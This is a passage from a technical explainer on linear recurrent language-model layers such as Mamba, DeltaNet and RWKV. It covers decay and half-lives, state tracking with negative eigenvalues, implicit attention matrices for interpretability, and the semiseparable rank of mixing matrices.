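| 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.0000000002 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.90 |

In a selective layer the decay changes from token to token, so a typical value can misrepresent how much content the layer retains. If nine tokens have a decay of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.01, the median corresponds to a half-life of 69 tokens, but less than 1% of the content survives all ten. Adding up the logarithms of the decays is therefore a better way to summarise retention over a stretch of text.

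Mamba multiplies each state entry by exp(ΔₜA) at every token, so the entry's existing content halves once the step sizes since it was written add up to 0.693/|A|. With A = −1, a constant step of 0.01 gives a half-life of about 69 tokens, and a step of 0.1 gives about 7. The step size depends on the current token, so the decay can speed up or slow down along the sequence.

*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) makes this comparison exact for HiPPO, a forerunner of S4 whose state entries are the coefficients of a polynomial approximating the past input. The paper shows that multiplying the whole update by a speed computed from the input is equivalent to running an ordinary HiPPO system on stretched time. In a small copying task, the learned speed stayed low on filler tokens and rose sharply on the tokens the model had to copy.

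A Mamba channel has several state entries, each with its own A, but they share one step size. If one entry has A = −1 and another has A = −10, the second entry's half-life is a tenth of the first's, whatever the text. Gated linear attention computes a separate decay for each entry, so the ratio between half-lives can change with the text.

### When the order of the tokens matters

Diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so their product is the same in any order. The weight between tokens j and i therefore doesn't depend on the order of the transitions between them. Reordering the words themselves would usually change the weight, though, because the short convolution and the lower layers make each token's transition depend on its context.

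Delta-rule transitions generally don't commute. Multiplying two of them out gives

(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ) = I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ + β₁β₂(k₂ᵀk₁)k₂k₁ᵀ

In the opposite order, the last term contains k₁k₂ᵀ instead of k₂k₁ᵀ. The two results agree only if the keys are orthogonal (which makes the last term zero), the keys are parallel, or one β is zero.

Suppose a state with one value channel holds (0, 1), β = 1, and the keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (1, 1)/√2. Erasing along k₁ first changes nothing, because the state has no component in that direction, and erasing along k₂ then gives (−0.5, 0.5). In the other order, erasing along k₂ gives (−0.5, 0.5), and erasing along k₁ then sets the first entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0.5).

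### What many delta-rule steps do together

Although the order matters, a product of n delta-rule factors has a simple form. Let Pₙ be the product, with the latest factor on the left, and suppose that the first n − 1 factors multiply to the identity minus n − 1 outer products:

Pₙ₋₁ = I − k₁w₁ᵀ − … − kₙ₋₁wₙ₋₁ᵀ

The next factor gives

Pₙ = (I − βₙkₙkₙᵀ)Pₙ₋₁ = Pₙ₋₁ − kₙ(βₙkₙᵀPₙ₋₁)

The bracket is a row vector. Calling it wₙᵀ adds one more outer product of the same kind, and since the form holds for a single factor with w₁ = β₁k₁, it holds for any number:

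Pₙ = I − Σᵢ kᵢwᵢᵀ, where wₙ = βₙ(kₙ − Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₙ₎ (kₙᵀkᵢ)wᵢ)

This is the *WY form*, named after the usual letters for its two factors. A sum of n outer products has rank at most n, so n tokens change the old state by a matrix of rank at most n. Each wᵢ is a combination of the keys up to token i. A query orthogonal to every key after token j therefore retrieves token j's contribution unchanged. With 128-dimensional keys, ten tokens leave the old state unchanged along at least 118 independent directions.

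Diagonal decay is very different, since a single token can shrink every direction at once. Gated DeltaNet does both.

### Tracking a changing condition

The distinction between decay, erasure and other transitions matters most in *state tracking*, where tokens change a condition and the model must report its current state. The simplest case is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each 1 flips the answer, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

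A one-number state can track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On a 1, the layer multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1, and on a 0 it leaves the state alone. Starting from 0, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the states 1, 1, 0, 1. A layer that only adds could instead count the ones and compute the remainder at the output, but the count would eventually exceed the available precision, and the output network would have to learn a function that switches between 0 and 1 each time the count rises by one.

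The multiplier −1 is an *eigenvalue*, a factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The usual decays and the eigenvalues of a DeltaNet transition with a unit-length key all lie between 0 and 1. The DeltaNet eigenvalues are 1 − β along the key and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it.

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that layers whose transition matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues cannot solve parity for strings of every length. On a long run of ones, the state settles down or grows steadily, and at finite precision the model can no longer distinguish one step from the next. To solve parity, at least one layer needs a negative or complex eigenvalue. The simplest choice is −1, which flips the state without shrinking it. An eigenvalue of −0.9 also flips the state,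 but shrinks it to 0.003% of its original size after 100 ones.

Counting in threes is harder than counting in twos. Repeatedly multiplying by a real number can alternate between two values but can't cycle through three, so some product of transitions must have a complex eigenvalue, which means it rotates the state. Grazzi and colleagues proved that real diagonal and triangular transitions cannot produce such a rotation, even with negative entries.

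Rotations can come from swaps. Let v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which is (e₁ − e₂)/√2 if eᵢ denotes the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Then

I − 2vvᵀ = rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

This matrix maps (a, b, c) to (b, a, c). It is a DeltaNet transition with β = 2, which reflects the state instead of erasing part of it. A second factor, built from (e₂ − e₃)/√2, then swaps the last two items to give (b, c, a), so the product is a three-cycle. Reversing the order of the factors gives the inverse cycle, (c, a, b).

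The WY form shows why one factor cannot produce a three-cycle. A single factor differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 1, so in three dimensions it leaves every vector in a plane unchanged. A three-cycle leaves only vectors with three equal entries unchanged, so it differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 2 and needs at least two factors.

### The limits of diagonal layers

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) used permutations of five items to study how much a model can compute by stacking diagonal layers. For example, a model might read about five people who repeatedly trade coins and then have to determine who holds which coin. A simple recurrent network with a nonlinear update can solve this problem at any sequence length with one layer.

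Their proof compares models with families of circuits. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Composing permutations of five items is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, although nobody has proved it.

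Merrill and colleagues showed that S4 and Mamba can compute only functions in TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. S4's product of transitions is a power of one fixed matrix, and Mamba's splits into separate products of ordinary numbers. TC⁰ circuits can compute both. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither model can compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations with a fixed number of layers. The proof doesn't cover products of general matrices, so it doesn't apply to DeltaNet.

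This is a worst-case result for sequences of unlimited length, and it depends on how the task's input is written. Tracking a chess game is this hard when each move lists only its starting and ending squares, but standard chess notation may make it easier.

Merrill and colleagues tested models on three sets of 60 operations: the even permutations of five items, a simpler non-commuting set, and addition modulo 60. They looked for the smallest number of layers each model needed to solve more than 90% of whole sequences. A one-layer nonlinear network and a one-layer variant of S4 with a full transition matrix computed from the input both succeeded at every tested length on all three sets. S4, Mamba and a transformer needed more layers for longer sequences on both non-commuting sets.

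The theory predicts this only for the permutations of five items, since TC⁰ circuits can solve the simpler non-commuting set. The models may be unable to express the solution, or training may fail to find it. S4 and Mamba were never worse than the transformer on these two tasks and often needed fewer layers, so the recurrence helped in practice.

### Negative eigenvalues, extra factors and rotations

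Grazzi and colleagues changed only the range of the transitions. In Mamba they replaced each decay s with 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet they doubled β inside the transition. Both changes let the eigenvalues range from −1 to 1 without making the state grow. The researchers trained small models on parity and on arithmetic modulo a fixed number, with and without brackets. Training sequences had 3 to 40 tokens, and test sequences had 40 to 256.

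Lahoti and colleagues later tested the same kinds of task on Mamba-3, which rotates pairs of state entries by an angle computed from the token. Rotating by 180 degrees on every 1 solves parity, and rotating by 120 degrees counts modulo 3. The first four rows of the table come from Grazzi and colleagues, who report the best of three runs, and the rest come from Lahoti and colleagues. A score of 0 means random guessing, and 100 is perfect.

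| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 19.4 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 26.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation angles | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
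| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The parity results match the theory closely. Negative eigenvalues let even a diagonal model solve parity, but they help Mamba much less with arithmetic, which requires longer cycles. The fixed-angle version of Mamba-3 also fails, so the angle has to depend on the token. The bracket scores differ too much between the two papers to compare models across them.

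Grazzi and colleagues tested models on permutations of five items, and the results matched what the algebra of swaps predicts. When each token either swapped two items or left everything in place, a single DeltaNet layer with the wider range learned the task fully, while five layers with the usual range barely got past the training length of 32. When each token could be any permutation, every model failed before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens let the five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range work up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in every version.

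The change did little harm to ordinary language modelling. DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters trained stably on 100 billion tokens. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was slightly worse on validation data but better on code and mathematics. The improvement is consistent with state tracking being useful in those domains, although perplexity alone cannot show that the models track state.

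*DeltaProduct* (2025) adds factors to each token's transition instead of spreading an operation over several tokens. It applies the delta rule several times per token, with a different key each time, so the transition is the identity plus a matrix whose rank is at most the number of steps. Two steps are enough for a three-cycle, and four for any permutation of five items, if the eigenvalues can reach −1. The computation needed for the recurrence grows in proportion to the number of steps.

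In *Fixed-Point RNNs*, Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) use a diagonal layer to compute the same result as a recurrence with a dense transition matrix. They apply the layer repeatedly to the same input, mix its channels between rounds, and stop when the output barely changes. They trained on sequences of 16 permutations of five items and tested on sequences more than three times as long. Two-layer Mamba and Mamba-2 models failed even at length 16, while a single fixed-point layer learned the task and did better on longer sequences with more rounds.

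On arithmetic with brackets, their two-layer model scored 28.0, compared with the 20.0 that Grazzi and colleagues had earlier reported for DeltaNet. Compared with the 26.0 in the table, its advantage shrinks from 8 points to 2.

To copy text well, the fixed-point model also has to compute its coefficients from its previous outputs. This change raised copying accuracy from 11% to 94% on sequences twice the training length. An analyst can still freeze the coefficients and write a mixing matrix, but the matrix then shows less of the computation, because earlier content can change how the layer handles later content.

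Each rotation in Mamba-3 turns a fixed pair of state entries. Because rotations in the same plane commute, a layer can keep a cyclic count, but its product of transitions cannot distinguish the two orders of swaps that produced opposite three-cycles. Parity and modular arithmetic tasks do not test this limitation. In the mixing matrix, the accumulated angle can also reverse the sign of a weight even when the query and key point the same way.

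### Recency in trained models

Decay below 1 favors recent tokens, but how strongly depends on the decay values the model learns. Qin and colleagues recorded these values in 160-million-parameter models reading 2,048-token passages of Shakespeare. With Mamba-2's decay formula, the layer medians clustered around 0.8, which corresponds to a half-life of three tokens, and none fell below 0.6. Some layers of gated linear attention had medians near 0.2. These medians describe typical memory but can miss a few heads or channels that decay slowly and retain information longer.

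Training seems to favour fairly short memory. The TNL layer normally uses fixed decays close to 1, but when Qin and colleagues made them learnable, their medians ended around 0.8. They also tested a simpler decay formula with different starting values, and most layers ended with lower decays than they started with. They conclude that medians of about 0.8 work best. But in their own tests, the simpler formula performed best when it started at 0.99, and higher starting values led to higher final medians.

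Some of this preference probably comes from the text, since nearby words are the most useful for predicting the next one. Decay also helps layers that can already erase selectively. In a 1.45-billion-parameter model with delta-style updates, adding a single decay per head that started near 0.99 lowered the prediction loss from 2.591 to 2.507.

Movahedi and colleagues argue that selectivity itself causes recency bias. They consider a gate that applies a sigmoid to a weighted random input plus a bias, and define memory as the expected number of tokens for which the gate stays above 0.99. They state that this number falls exponentially with the squared size of the weights. The gate exceeds 0.99 only when the sigmoid's input exceeds about 4.6. For a bias of 6 and independent normal inputs, the expected run is about 11.5 tokens with weights of size 1 and about 3 with size 2, which supports the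 direction of the claim. But with a bias below 4.6, larger weights make high gate values more frequent, so the argument applies only to gates that would otherwise stay open. It also assumes random inputs, which a trained gate does not receive.

In a behavioural test of retrieval, Lahoti and colleagues hid a fact in filler text and asked 1.5-billion-parameter models to recall it. On one version of the task, Mamba-2 scored 100% at 1,024 tokens, 53.8% at 2,048 and 11.8% at 4,096, which was twice its training length. Gated DeltaNet scored 100%, 93.8% and 49.8% at the same lengths. Decay could explain the decline, but models also write more overlapping keys into the state when the text is longer, and these scores don't separate the two causes.

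Decay very close to 1 has the opposite drawback. In LightNet, another linear-attention layer, computing the keys and decays from the same parameters raised the average decay from 0.97 to 0.99. In a model with 1.45 billion parameters, sharing the parameters this way increased the loss from 2.561 to 2.620. Qin and colleagues attribute the higher loss to dilution, in which a layer spreads its weight thinly over many tokens.

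Dilution is averaging across positions within one layer, whereas over-smoothing means that the vectors of different tokens become more alike from one layer to the next. Decay values cannot establish that over-smoothing occurs, because residual connections, gates and channel mixers also change those vectors. A test would have to compare the token vectors themselves at each layer.

### Reading learned transitions

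Learned transitions are most informative about what a layer cannot do. If all decay factors in a head stay below 0.9, less than 0.003% of a write remains after 100 tokens, and only an extremely large read could recover it. If no layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue, the model cannot compute parity exactly for strings of unlimited length, though it may still handle short ones.

The reverse inferences are much weaker. A decay of 0.999 shows that the layer retains its content, but that content may be useless, or the layer may never read it. A negative eigenvalue makes tracking possible, but the model may use it for something else. Goffinet and colleagues add that in Mamba-type models the state is a learned summary, so how long an entry lasts does not show what it represents. Each entry in HiPPO, by contrast, has a fixed mathematical meaning.

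The individual entries of DeltaNet's transition matrix are partly arbitrary. Applying the same rotation to all keys and queries in a head changes these entries but leaves every output unchanged. The eigenvalues also stay the same, so they are safer to compare between heads.

Eigenvalues of single transitions can still fail to reveal what several tokens do together. The swaps that make up a three-cycle each have only the eigenvalues 1 and −1, but their product rotates the state by 120 degrees and has complex eigenvalues. To find a counter of this kind, an analyst has to multiply the transitions for all the tokens that together carry out one step of the count.

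## Adding the convolution, gate and normalisation to the matrix

Queries, keys and transitions describe only the recurrence. Its mixing matrix M acts on values that the short convolution has already blended across several tokens, and the gate may still suppress the resulting outputs.

In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) extend the matrix to the rest of the block. They write each part as a token-to-token matrix, freeze the entries that depend on the input, and multiply the matrices.

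### One matrix for each part

With the usual window of four tokens, the convolution's output for one channel at position i is f₀xᵢ + f₁xᵢ₋₁ + f₂xᵢ₋₂ + f₃xᵢ₋₃. The corresponding banded matrix F has f₀ on the main diagonal, f₁, f₂ and f₃ on the next three diagonals below it, and zeros everywhere else. The filter is the same for every text, so F needs no freezing.

Next comes the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid: SiLU(c) = c · sigmoid(c). If the analyst records the sigmoid at each position and treats it as a constant, the activation becomes a diagonal matrix S. The gate becomes a diagonal matrix G in the same way, because it rescales each position separately. For one channel, the whole chain is

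H = G M S F

The rightmost matrix acts first. Written out for one pair of tokens, with gᵢ and sₖ as the diagonal entries of G and S, the weight is

Hᵢⱼ = gᵢ Σₖ Mᵢₖ sₖ fₖ₋ⱼ

The sum runs over positions k from j to j + 3, or to i if i comes first. A token can therefore affect a later output through its own write or the writes of the next three tokens.

The earlier four-token example, in which token 2 had a column of zeros, shows the effect. Keep its coefficients, add a convolution with f₀ = 1 and f₁ = 0.5, set every activation factor to 1, and let the gate be 1 for the first three tokens and 0.1 for the fourth:

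| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 4, recurrence alone | 0.9 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| With the convolution | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| With the convolution and gate | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Token 2 now has a weight because half of its value enters the state along with token 3's. The gate then shrinks the whole row. A gate can also reverse the sign of a row, since SiLU's output can be as low as about −0.28. The activation factors lie between 0 and 1, so they can only shrink a write.

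### What the published formula leaves out

Zimerman and colleagues drop the linear maps at the start and end of the block because these mix channels but not tokens. They also ignore biases, and their matrix for the recurrence omits Mamba's direct term for the current input. H therefore does not quite reproduce the block.

Two of the gaps are easy to close. The analyst can add the direct term's learned constant to the diagonal of M before the multiplication. The convolution's bias produces an extra output that belongs to no token, so the analyst must keep it as a separate term. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes both in its decomposition of Mamba.

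When the input and output linear maps are included, the weight for a pair of tokens becomes a matrix, W_out diag(Hᵢⱼ) W_in, because these maps mix the channels. Each channel has its own H, and diag(Hᵢⱼ) contains the pair's weights across all channels. Multiplying the full matrix by token j's vector gives token j's contribution to the block's output at i. Attention maps for Mamba usually average H over channels, which ignores how strongly the output map uses each channel and lets positive and negative weights cancel.

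The two methods differ in how they handle the activation. Pitorro and Treviso observe that SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs, and conclude that no exact split into tokens is possible unless an additive function replaces the activation. They tried several approximations and got the lowest error by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to the convolution's output. The true activation is SiLU(1) = 0.73. Separate SiLUs give 1.76 and −0.27, which add up to 1.49. Freezing the sigmoid at its actual value, sigmoid(1) = 0.73, gives 1.46 and −0.73, which add up to the true activation.

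Freezing the activation is exact here, and LaTIM already freezes the block's gate, so there is little reason to treat the two differently. However, the frozen factor depends on both tokens, and the split attributes that dependence to neither. Pitorro and Treviso also retrained Mamba without this activation, which removed the decomposition error, and they report similar task performance.

### Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV

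Mamba-2 adds a root-mean-square normalisation over groups of channels after the gate. After recording the divisor for each token, the analyst can write this step as another diagonal matrix N on the left, giving H = N G M S F. Zimerman and colleagues' formula for the divisor subtracts the mean first, but root-mean-square normalisation does not, so code should follow the model's own definition.

Normalisation also changes how to read the gate. If the gate multiplies every channel in a group by 0.1, the divisor shrinks by the same factor and the two cancel. A row that looks weak in G M S F may therefore be as strong as any other in the full matrix.

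Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that combines a recurrence with local attention, has a convolution and a gate but no activation between the convolution and the recurrence. Its recurrent block is H = G M F. The entries of M are simple because each channel's state is a single number and the layer reads it out unchanged:

Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁) · √(1 − aⱼ²) · rⱼ

Here aⱼ is the decay and rⱼ is an input gate between 0 and 1, both computed from token j. Because of the square root, a token that keeps more of the past state writes less to it. A token with a decay of 0.99 writes at no more than 14% of full strength, and one with a decay of 0.5 writes at up to 87%. M contains no query, so the current token can affect how much of the past its output contains only through the output gate and the current decay.

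The RWKV construction uses version 4 of the model, which computes a weighted average of past values. Before normalisation, an earlier token j has weight exp(kⱼ − (i − 1 − j)w), where w is a fixed decay rate for the channel, and the current token i gets a separate learned bonus. Dividing by the sum of these weights makes each row add up to one, as in softmax attention, before the gate rescales it. The printed matrix mislabels some key indices, so an analyst should build the entries from the recurrence.

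Instead of a convolution, RWKV has a *token shift*, which blends each token's vector with the previous token's before the layer computes its gate, keys and values. Zimerman and colleagues keep the shift for gates and keys, where freezing absorbs it, but ignore it for values. It is hard to add there because a linear map that mixes channels sits between the shift and the weighted average, so the two don't multiply into one token-to-token matrix per channel. An exact version needs a small matrix for every pair of tokens.

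| Block | Matrix | Left out of the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Gate × recurrence × activation × convolution | Channel-mixing maps, biases, direct input term |
| Mamba-2 | Normalisation × gate × recurrence × activation × convolution | The same |
| Griffin | Gate × recurrence × convolution | Channel-mixing maps, biases |
| RWKV-4 | Gate × weighted average | Channel-mixing maps, token shift on values |
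| RetNet | Gate and normalisation × recurrence | Channel-mixing maps |

### Which parts matter for image maps

Zimerman and colleagues tested the parts by removing them one at a time from the matrices of Vision Mamba-small, an image classifier. For each version, they weighted the matrices by gradients to produce a heatmap of how much each image patch contributed to the predicted class. They then compared the highlighted region with the labelled outline of the object. The main score is mean intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over object and background.

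| Matrix used | Mean intersection over union | Pixel accuracy | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 62.51 | 79.60 | 86.40 |
| Without activation | 62.41 | 79.32 | 86.22 |
| Without gate | 55.78 | 75.11 | 80.12 |
| Without convolution | 50.64 | 70.01 | 78.87 |
| Recurrence alone | 53.19 | 72.39 | 80.09 |

Omitting only the convolution gives a lower score than using the bare recurrence, on all three measures. The parts therefore don't contribute independently. Adding the gate and activation to the bare recurrence lowers the main score by 2.55 points, but adding the gate when the convolution and activation are already present raises it by 6.73. An analyst who can include only some of the parts may therefore get a worse map by adding more of them to the product.

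The convolution may help because it spreads each weight over neighbouring patches, which suits an object that fills a connected region. Without the convolution, the gate might leave isolated bright patches that overlap poorly with the object's outline. Zimerman and colleagues describe the smoothing in their example maps but did not test this explanation.

Small differences in the table, such as the 0.10 points for the activation, mean little, because a recurrence-only matrix scored 53.19 in the ablation but 54.24 in earlier work by Ali and colleagues on the same model and dataset. The benefit of the full matrix also depends on the heatmap method. Its gain over the earlier recurrence-only matrix was 8.3 points with gradient weighting but 2.2 points with the raw matrices.

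Overlap with the object is also an indirect test of whether a map describes the model. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, even a perfectly accurate map of it would score badly. Perturbation tests, which mask the inputs that a map ranks highest or lowest, measure the model's behaviour more directly, and they also favoured the full matrix.

### What freezing hides

H reproduces a block's output only on the input that supplied its entries, since a changed input brings new queries, keys, decays and gates. A linear-attention layer with one-number tokens shows how large the error can be. Let each token's query, key and value all equal the token itself, so q = k = v = x. Then

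o₂ = x₂x₁ · x₁ + x₂x₂ · x₂ = x₂x₁² + x₂³

Token 1 contributes x₂x₁² to the output. Its frozen weight is x₂x₁, the query times the key. The derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, twice the frozen weight, because changing x₁ changes the key as well as the value. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 26, the frozen weight is 6 and the derivative is 12. The table compares the predictions from the frozen weight and the derivative with the result of rerunning the layer.

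| Change to the input | Frozen matrix predicts | Derivative predicts | Actual change in o₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 3 to 3.01 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.1202 |
| x₁ from 3 to 4 | +6 | +12 | +14 |
| x₁ from 3 to 0 | −18 | −36 | −18 |
| x₂ from 2 to 3 | +4 | +21 | +28 |

The derivative is accurate for the small change, but its error grows with larger changes. The frozen matrix correctly predicts the effect of deleting x₁, but only because x₁ affects nothing else in this layer. It is least accurate for x₂, which also sets the query and so rescales everything the layer reads.

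Derivatives have the opposite weakness, because multiplying each one by its token and adding the results does not give the output. Here the sum is 3 × 12 + 2 × 21 = 78, three times the true value. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in whole transformers, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Freezing the gates, normalisation divisors and attention weights gave a linear map that reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian, the table of all derivatives, did not reproduce it. Despite the paper's title, the frozen map is accurate only at the input where it was computed, not at nearby inputs.

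The analyst also has to choose which terms to freeze. In the example, they could freeze the keys and values and treat the query as the variable. The output would then be x₂ multiplied by a frozen weight of x₁² + x₂² = 13, which is again 26, but all of it would be attributed to token 2. Both attributions are exact, so exactness is no reason to prefer one. Analysts usually follow the values because that matches how people read attention maps.

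### Influence through the transitions

In a selective layer, a token also changes how long earlier content lasts. Let wₛ be what the layer writes at token s. For a diagonal layer, the derivative of a later state is

∂hₜ/∂xₛ = (Aₜ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁) [ (∂Aₛ/∂xₛ) hₛ₋₁ + ∂wₛ/∂xₛ ]

The first term in the bracket is missing from the frozen matrix. It multiplies the entire earlier state, so token 2 in the four-token example affects the output even though its column is all zeros. If a slight change to token 2 raised its transition from 0.9 to 1.0, the fourth output of the recurrence would rise from 19 to 20.

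Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, measure influence by the size of the true derivative, which includes both terms. They prove that in a layer with diagonal transitions strictly between 0 and 1, this influence falls at least exponentially with distance. The largest transition value sets the guaranteed rate, so a single channel with a value near 0.999 makes the guarantee weak. They also measured a roughly exponential fall in Mamba models of several sizes, both at initialisation and during training.

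In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) use "Jacobian" for the product of read, transitions and write, which is the frozen weight. The true derivative would also include how those three quantities change with the image. The paper describes the resulting scores as faithful by construction, but a high score shows only that a patch's value has a large weight in the outputs when the coefficients are held fixed, not that altering the patch would change the diagnosis.

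### Choosing between the matrix, the derivative and an intervention

The frozen matrix shows how a layer assembled one particular output. It supports exact statements such as "token 1 supplied 9 of the 19". The Jacobian measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token vectors, through every route. Replacing one word with another is rarely a small change, so claims about what the model would have done with different text require changing the input and running the model again.

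Intervening on part of the input captures all of its effects on the output, but the result depends on what replaces it. Wang and colleagues fed images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added random noise to either the first or the last 32. Mamba's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.8% with noise at the start and to 12.6% with noise at the end, close to chance for ten classes. A transformer lost more from noise at the start. The test shows that Mamba depended heavily on the last pixels, but noise can disrupt the decays and gates as well as the values, and these causes can't be separated from accuracy alone.

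The same code can compute both the frozen weights and the Jacobian. Golden's method treats selected quantities as constants during differentiation and leaves the forward pass unchanged. For a recurrent layer, these would be the queries, keys, transitions, write strengths, gates, activation factors and normalisation divisors. Differentiating the output with respect to the input then gives the frozen weights, or the ordinary Jacobian if these quantities are no longer held constant.

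An analyst can split the effect of an intervention in the same way. Rerunning the layer with a changed token but the old coefficients must give exactly the change that H predicts, so a mismatch points to a mistake in the matrix. Rerunning it with recomputed coefficients gives the full effect, and the difference between the two runs is the effect of the changed coefficients.

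## The rank of a layer's matrix and how much memory trained models use

In a recurrent layer, earlier tokens can affect later outputs only through the state. The size of the state therefore limits the rank of certain parts of the mixing matrix M, and an analyst can use those ranks to estimate how much of the state a trained model uses.

### Past-to-future blocks and order

For a text of T tokens, the rows of M after position k and the columns up to k form the *past-to-future block* Hₖ, which contains the weight of every token up to k in every later output. The *order* of M is the largest rank of any Hₖ, for k from 1 to T − 1.

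In the earlier four-token example, the block for k = 2 has the rows (0.45, 0) and (0.9, 0), so its rank is 1. The other two blocks are a single column and a single row, and both also have rank 1. The matrix therefore has order 1, and the layer's state is one number. In general, a layer with a state of N numbers has a matrix of order at most N.

To prove this, take a token i after the cut and a token j at or before it. The transitions between them split at the cut:

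Mᵢⱼ = [qᵢᵀ Aᵢ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁] · [Aₖ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁ kⱼ]

The left bracket is a row of N numbers that does not depend on j, and the right bracket is a column of N numbers that does not depend on i. Stacking the rows for all future tokens gives a matrix Rₖ, and placing the columns for all past tokens side by side gives a matrix Wₖ, so Hₖ = RₖWₖ. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and Wₖ has only N rows, so Hₖ has rank at most N. Dao and Gu use this factorisation for state-space models. It holds for any transitions, including decay, delta-rule erasure and rotation.

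Multiplying the factor Wₖ by the past values gives the state after token k, and the other factor, Rₖ, describes how later tokens read that state.

N counts only the numbers that serve a single value channel, so in a head with 128-number keys the order is at most 128.

Lower-triangular matrices of low order are called *semiseparable*. The converse of the result above also holds: a recurrence with r state numbers can reproduce any matrix of order r. Dao and Gu state this as a known result. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, prove it by constructing the recurrence:

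1. Factor every block as Hₖ = RₖWₖ, with an inner dimension equal to the block's rank.
2. Use the last column of Wₖ as the write of token k.
3. Use the first row of Rₖ as the read at token k + 1, applied to the state before that token's write.
4. Find the transition from the overlap between neighbouring blocks. Hₖ₊₁ without its last column equals Hₖ without its first row, so the rows of Wₖ₊₁, without their last entries, are combinations of the rows of Wₖ. The coefficients of those combinations form the transition matrix.
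5. Add the diagonal entries of M directly to the outputs.

The order is therefore the size of the smallest state that can reproduce how the layer's output depends on past inputs. For example, if a head's keys each have two numbers but are all multiples of (1, 1), a plain linear-attention layer stores two state numbers per value channel but needs only one.

Dao and Gu's definition also includes diagonal entries in the blocks. The identity matrix, which passes each token straight to its own output, therefore has order 0 under the definition above and order 1 under theirs. The two orders can differ by at most one, because including the diagonal adds only one row to each block. The difference matters for Mamba, whose direct input term changes the diagonal without using the state.

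### Why ordinary rank does not measure memory

Plain linear attention with every query and key equal to 1 computes a running sum. For four tokens, its matrix is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | | | |
| Output 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Output 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Output 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every past-to-future block contains only ones, so the order is 1. The whole matrix still has full rank, because subtracting each output from the next recovers all four inputs. Full rank means that all the outputs together determine the inputs, which is possible with a one-number state because the layer produces a new output at every token.

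A lower-triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, because its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Every causal softmax map is such a matrix, because softmax gives each token a positive weight on itself. A matrix's order cannot exceed its ordinary rank, because each block is part of the matrix.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) give incorrect bounds on ordinary rank in *JustDense*. They replaced the sequence-mixing layers of seven time-series models with freely learned matrices, which improved the average score in 26 of 35 combinations of model and task. One of their explanations is that the original layers had low rank. They claim that a softmax map has rank at most the head size P, and that a convolution with K + 1 filter entries has rank at most K + 1.

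A softmax head with P = 1 disproves the first bound. Let the queries be 0, 1 and 2 and the keys 0, ln 2 and ln 3. Exponentiating the query-key products gives

| | Key 0 | Key ln 2 | Key ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Query 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The determinant is 2, so the rank is 3, and dividing each row by its sum does not change the rank. The softmax also exponentiates each entry before rescaling the rows, which Park and colleagues overlook when they argue that it only rescales rows.

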